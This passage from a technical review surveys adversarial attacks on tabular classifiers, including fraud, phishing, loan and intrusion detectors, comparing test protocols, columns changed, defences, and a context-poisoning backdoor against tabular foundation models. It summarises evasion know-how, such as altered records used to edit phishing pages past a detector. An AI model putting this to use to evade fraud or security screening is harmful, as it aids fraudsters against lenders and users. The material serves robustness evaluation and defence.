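In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) also try to change as few columns as possible. Their attack learns the rules from data by looking for combinations of values that almost never occur. It then follows the gradient, moving each numerical column by at most a thirtieth of its range, while a category can change to any other. After each successful attack, it freezes the column that contributed least and repeats the attack on the rest. Finally, a logic solver adjusts a few columns to satisfy the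 rules.

Successful attacks changed 15–30% of the columns on average, or roughly two to four in tables of 10 to 13 columns. CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time under the same type of rules that earlier researchers had concluded protect classifiers well. They had based that conclusion on a phishing detector, where their best attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the altered records as instructions for editing 11 real phishing pages by hand, and got up to about 55% of them past the detector. Changing only a few columns made the instructions easier to carry out. The learned rules brought no further benefit because they missed subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different links.

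### How the test protocol changes the verdict

FraudBench keeps the data, model and attack size the same and varies only how the test handles rules. The table gives the number of valid records on which CAPGD changed the classifier's answer, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Discard invalid records afterwards | Restore the rules at every step | Restore the rules and limit the attacker's access |
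|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The attack almost never produced a valid loan record that changed the answer when it ignored the instalment formula, but it succeeded hundreds of times as often once it followed the formula. A tester who simply discarded the invalid records from the first attack would wrongly conclude that attacks almost never work. Limiting the attacker's access seems to help the attacker further because the share of changed answers that were valid rose from 73% to 100%, while the total number of changed answers stayed at about 2,830.

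Tests on the online payments greatly overstated the danger when they ignored the attacker's limited access. Zeng and colleagues score classifiers by how well they rank fraud above legitimate payments, with 1 as a perfect score. The neural network scored 0.433 on clean data and 0.079 when the attacker could alter every column. It scored 0.412 when the attacker could alter only the columns a fraudster could realistically change, because much of the useful evidence was in the other columns.

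The protocol can also change which model looks best. Under an attack that needs no gradients, the neural network ranked first of three models on the online payments, and XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees, ranked last. Discarding invalid records reversed the order. Zeng and colleagues did not run this attack with the rules built in, so neither ranking shows which model is safest against an attacker who follows the rules.

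Of the defences tested on the neural network, adversarial training worked best. On the loans, with rules and limited access, it raised the score from 0.105 to 0.316. Clipping numbers more than three standard deviations from the average made no difference, as expected given that the attack moved each number by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

That small limit also prevented any category from changing in the payment tests. A category stored as 1 could fall only to 0.9, and the repair step turned it back into 1. The results therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who completely falsifies one field.

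*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks with and without rules on a network intrusion detector that uses two numeric and two categorical features. HopSkipJump searches for the boundary between two labels using only the detector's predictions. It changed 81.8% of predictions without rules and 42.9% with them. The similar Boundary Attack changed 68.8% without rules and 9.4% with them. Without rules, HopSkipJump set columns that can hold only 0 or 1 to values as high as 247,739.

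Silva and colleagues combine several measures into a robustness score out of 100, which gives little weight to invalid or distant records. In the worst case, the detector scored 73 against attacks that ignored the rules and 13 against attacks that followed them. Testing without the rules therefore made the detector look more robust, because useless attacks counted as evidence of robustness.

Most of that gap comes from A2PM, an attack designed for tables, which changed 89.2% of predictions and appeared only in the group with rules. By the paper's formula, the detector would have scored about 56 against the other attacks in that group. Those attacks applied the rules only after they had finished, so 42.9% probably understates how well HopSkipJump could do if it followed the rules throughout.

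### Few columns or a short distance

Most of these tests limit how far a record moves, which reveals little about how many columns an attacker needs to change. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measures both the distance and the number of columns changed for five attacks on four models and 11 tables. On the numerical tables, the three attacks with an L-infinity limit typically changed 80–100% of the columns. On one physics table, these attacks moved records by an L2 distance of only about 0.2. DeepFool, which looks for the shortest L2 distance, changed about five to seven of that table's 28 columns (17–24%).

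None of the five attacks is designed to minimise the number of columns it changes, so an attack that was might need to change fewer. The five attacks also don't enforce the rules that the features obey. In a census table, eight categories take up 99 columns of zeros and ones, and two genuine records can differ in at most 16 of those columns. One attack changed about half of the 99, so the altered record could not belong to a real person.

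| Test | What limits the attack | Does it report the number of columns changed? | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPGD and CAA, by Simonetto and colleagues | L2 distance | No | All four kinds |
| CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues | Share of each numerical column's range, then as few columns as possible | Yes | Types, ranges and learned relations |
| FraudBench, by Zeng and colleagues | L-infinity distance | No | Depends on the protocol |
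| TabAttackBench, by He and colleagues | L-infinity or L2 distance | Yes | None |
| The intrusion test by Silva and colleagues | No fixed limit, but distant records count for less | No | Types and categories only |

CaFA's attacker is the closest to the one in this reference, but its numerical changes are small. None of these tests measures accuracy against an attacker who can write any permitted value into k columns. A defender can measure this by adapting a random search such as Sparse-RS. The adapted search would choose which of the attacker's columns to change, recalculate the columns that depend on them, and reject any proposal that breaks a rule.

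### Models that classify from examples in their input

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables, most of them artificial. The user gives the model a new record and some labelled examples, called the context, and the model classifies the record without further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used CAA to attack two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The attacker could alter the record but not the context.

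Both foundation models did badly under attack. On loan data, TabPFNv2's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 9.0% and TabICL's from 59.6% to 10.2%. XGBoost was 10.3% accurate under attack, while the most robust specialised network was still 52.6% accurate. An attacker doesn't need access to the foundation model, since loan records altered to fool a different network reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9%.

Djilani and colleagues propose a defence that changes the context without changing the model. They divide the context examples into five parts, attack each part while the other four serve as context, and replace it with the altered records under their correct labels. The table gives TabPFNv2's accuracy under CAA, again only for the class that attackers want to escape.

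| Data | No defence | Altered context | Adversarial training of the model's weights | Best specialised network with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 9.0% | 41.2% | 12.0% | 69.9% |
| Phishing pages | 25.2% | 69.4% | 31.2% | 91.8% |
| Intensive-care patients | 30.8% | 51.5% | 31.1% | 66.6% |

Changing the context helped much more than retraining the weights and barely affected clean accuracy. The best specialised network still did better on every table, but a different network was best each time, and some networks collapsed during adversarial training.

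The choice of attack matters as much here as it did for images. When Djilani and colleagues built the altered context with CAPGD alone, TabPFNv2 kept 94.7% accuracy on phishing pages under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA. Even the figures in the table are upper estimates, and they apply to attacks limited by distance rather than by the number of columns changed.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer TabPFN-2.5 alongside TabICL and XGBoost on network traffic. Adversarial changes to a record were more effective than random noise of the same size in most settings, but the attack could change every column and ignored the relations between columns.

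The context also needs protection. Nassiri and colleagues planted a marker in ten of its 2,000 examples and labelled those ten harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 96% of malicious traffic with the marker as harmless, and TabICL did so for more than 99%.

### When a consistency check is a defence

A consistency check stops an attacker who can't change the related columns together. Suppose a lender gets an applicant's salary from an employer, other income from a bank, and the total from a tax office. If one figure is false, they won't add up, and the lender can refuse the application or investigate, though it can't tell from the mismatch alone which figure is false. An attacker who controls two of the three sources can falsify both figures so that the sum still holds.

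The debt-to-income ratio in the loan example gives no such protection. The lender's software calculates it from the stated income, so it is always consistent with a false income. Calculating the ratio is still better than accepting one from the borrower, who could falsify it separately.

Rules learned from data are risky as checks because they can reject genuine people. In the bank customer data that Ben-Tov and colleagues used, one known pattern, that students are single and no older than 35, holds for 99.8% of customers, but older students exist. The 5,000 learned rules they chose for this table caught 75.1% of records in which they had deliberately broken a known pattern, but also rejected 11.7% of genuine records. A set of 3.5 million rules caught all of the altered records but rejected 85.6% of genuine ones. A defender should automatically reject only records that break a rule that is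 true by definition, and use learned rules at most to select records for review.

Relations between columns also matter when setting the budget, since one compromise can change several columns. In network traffic, for example, the packet count constrains the number of bytes per packet, so *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) recommends separating the columns an attacker controls from those that follow from them. In one of the traffic tables Nassiri and colleagues used, seven columns describing packet or segment sizes could each separate attacks from normal traffic with more than 97% accuracy. Someone who can change those sizes may change all seven columns at once.

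The same problem affects certificates. The certificates for the weather and house-price tables described earlier cover any values in a stated number of columns, so they also cover attackers who obey the rules. But an intruder at the credit bureau in the loan example could rewrite the debt payments, open accounts and total accounts, and the lender's software would then update the debt-to-income ratio. The record would then have four false columns and still pass every check. A certificate for three columns would not cover it, even though the intruder had compromised only one source.
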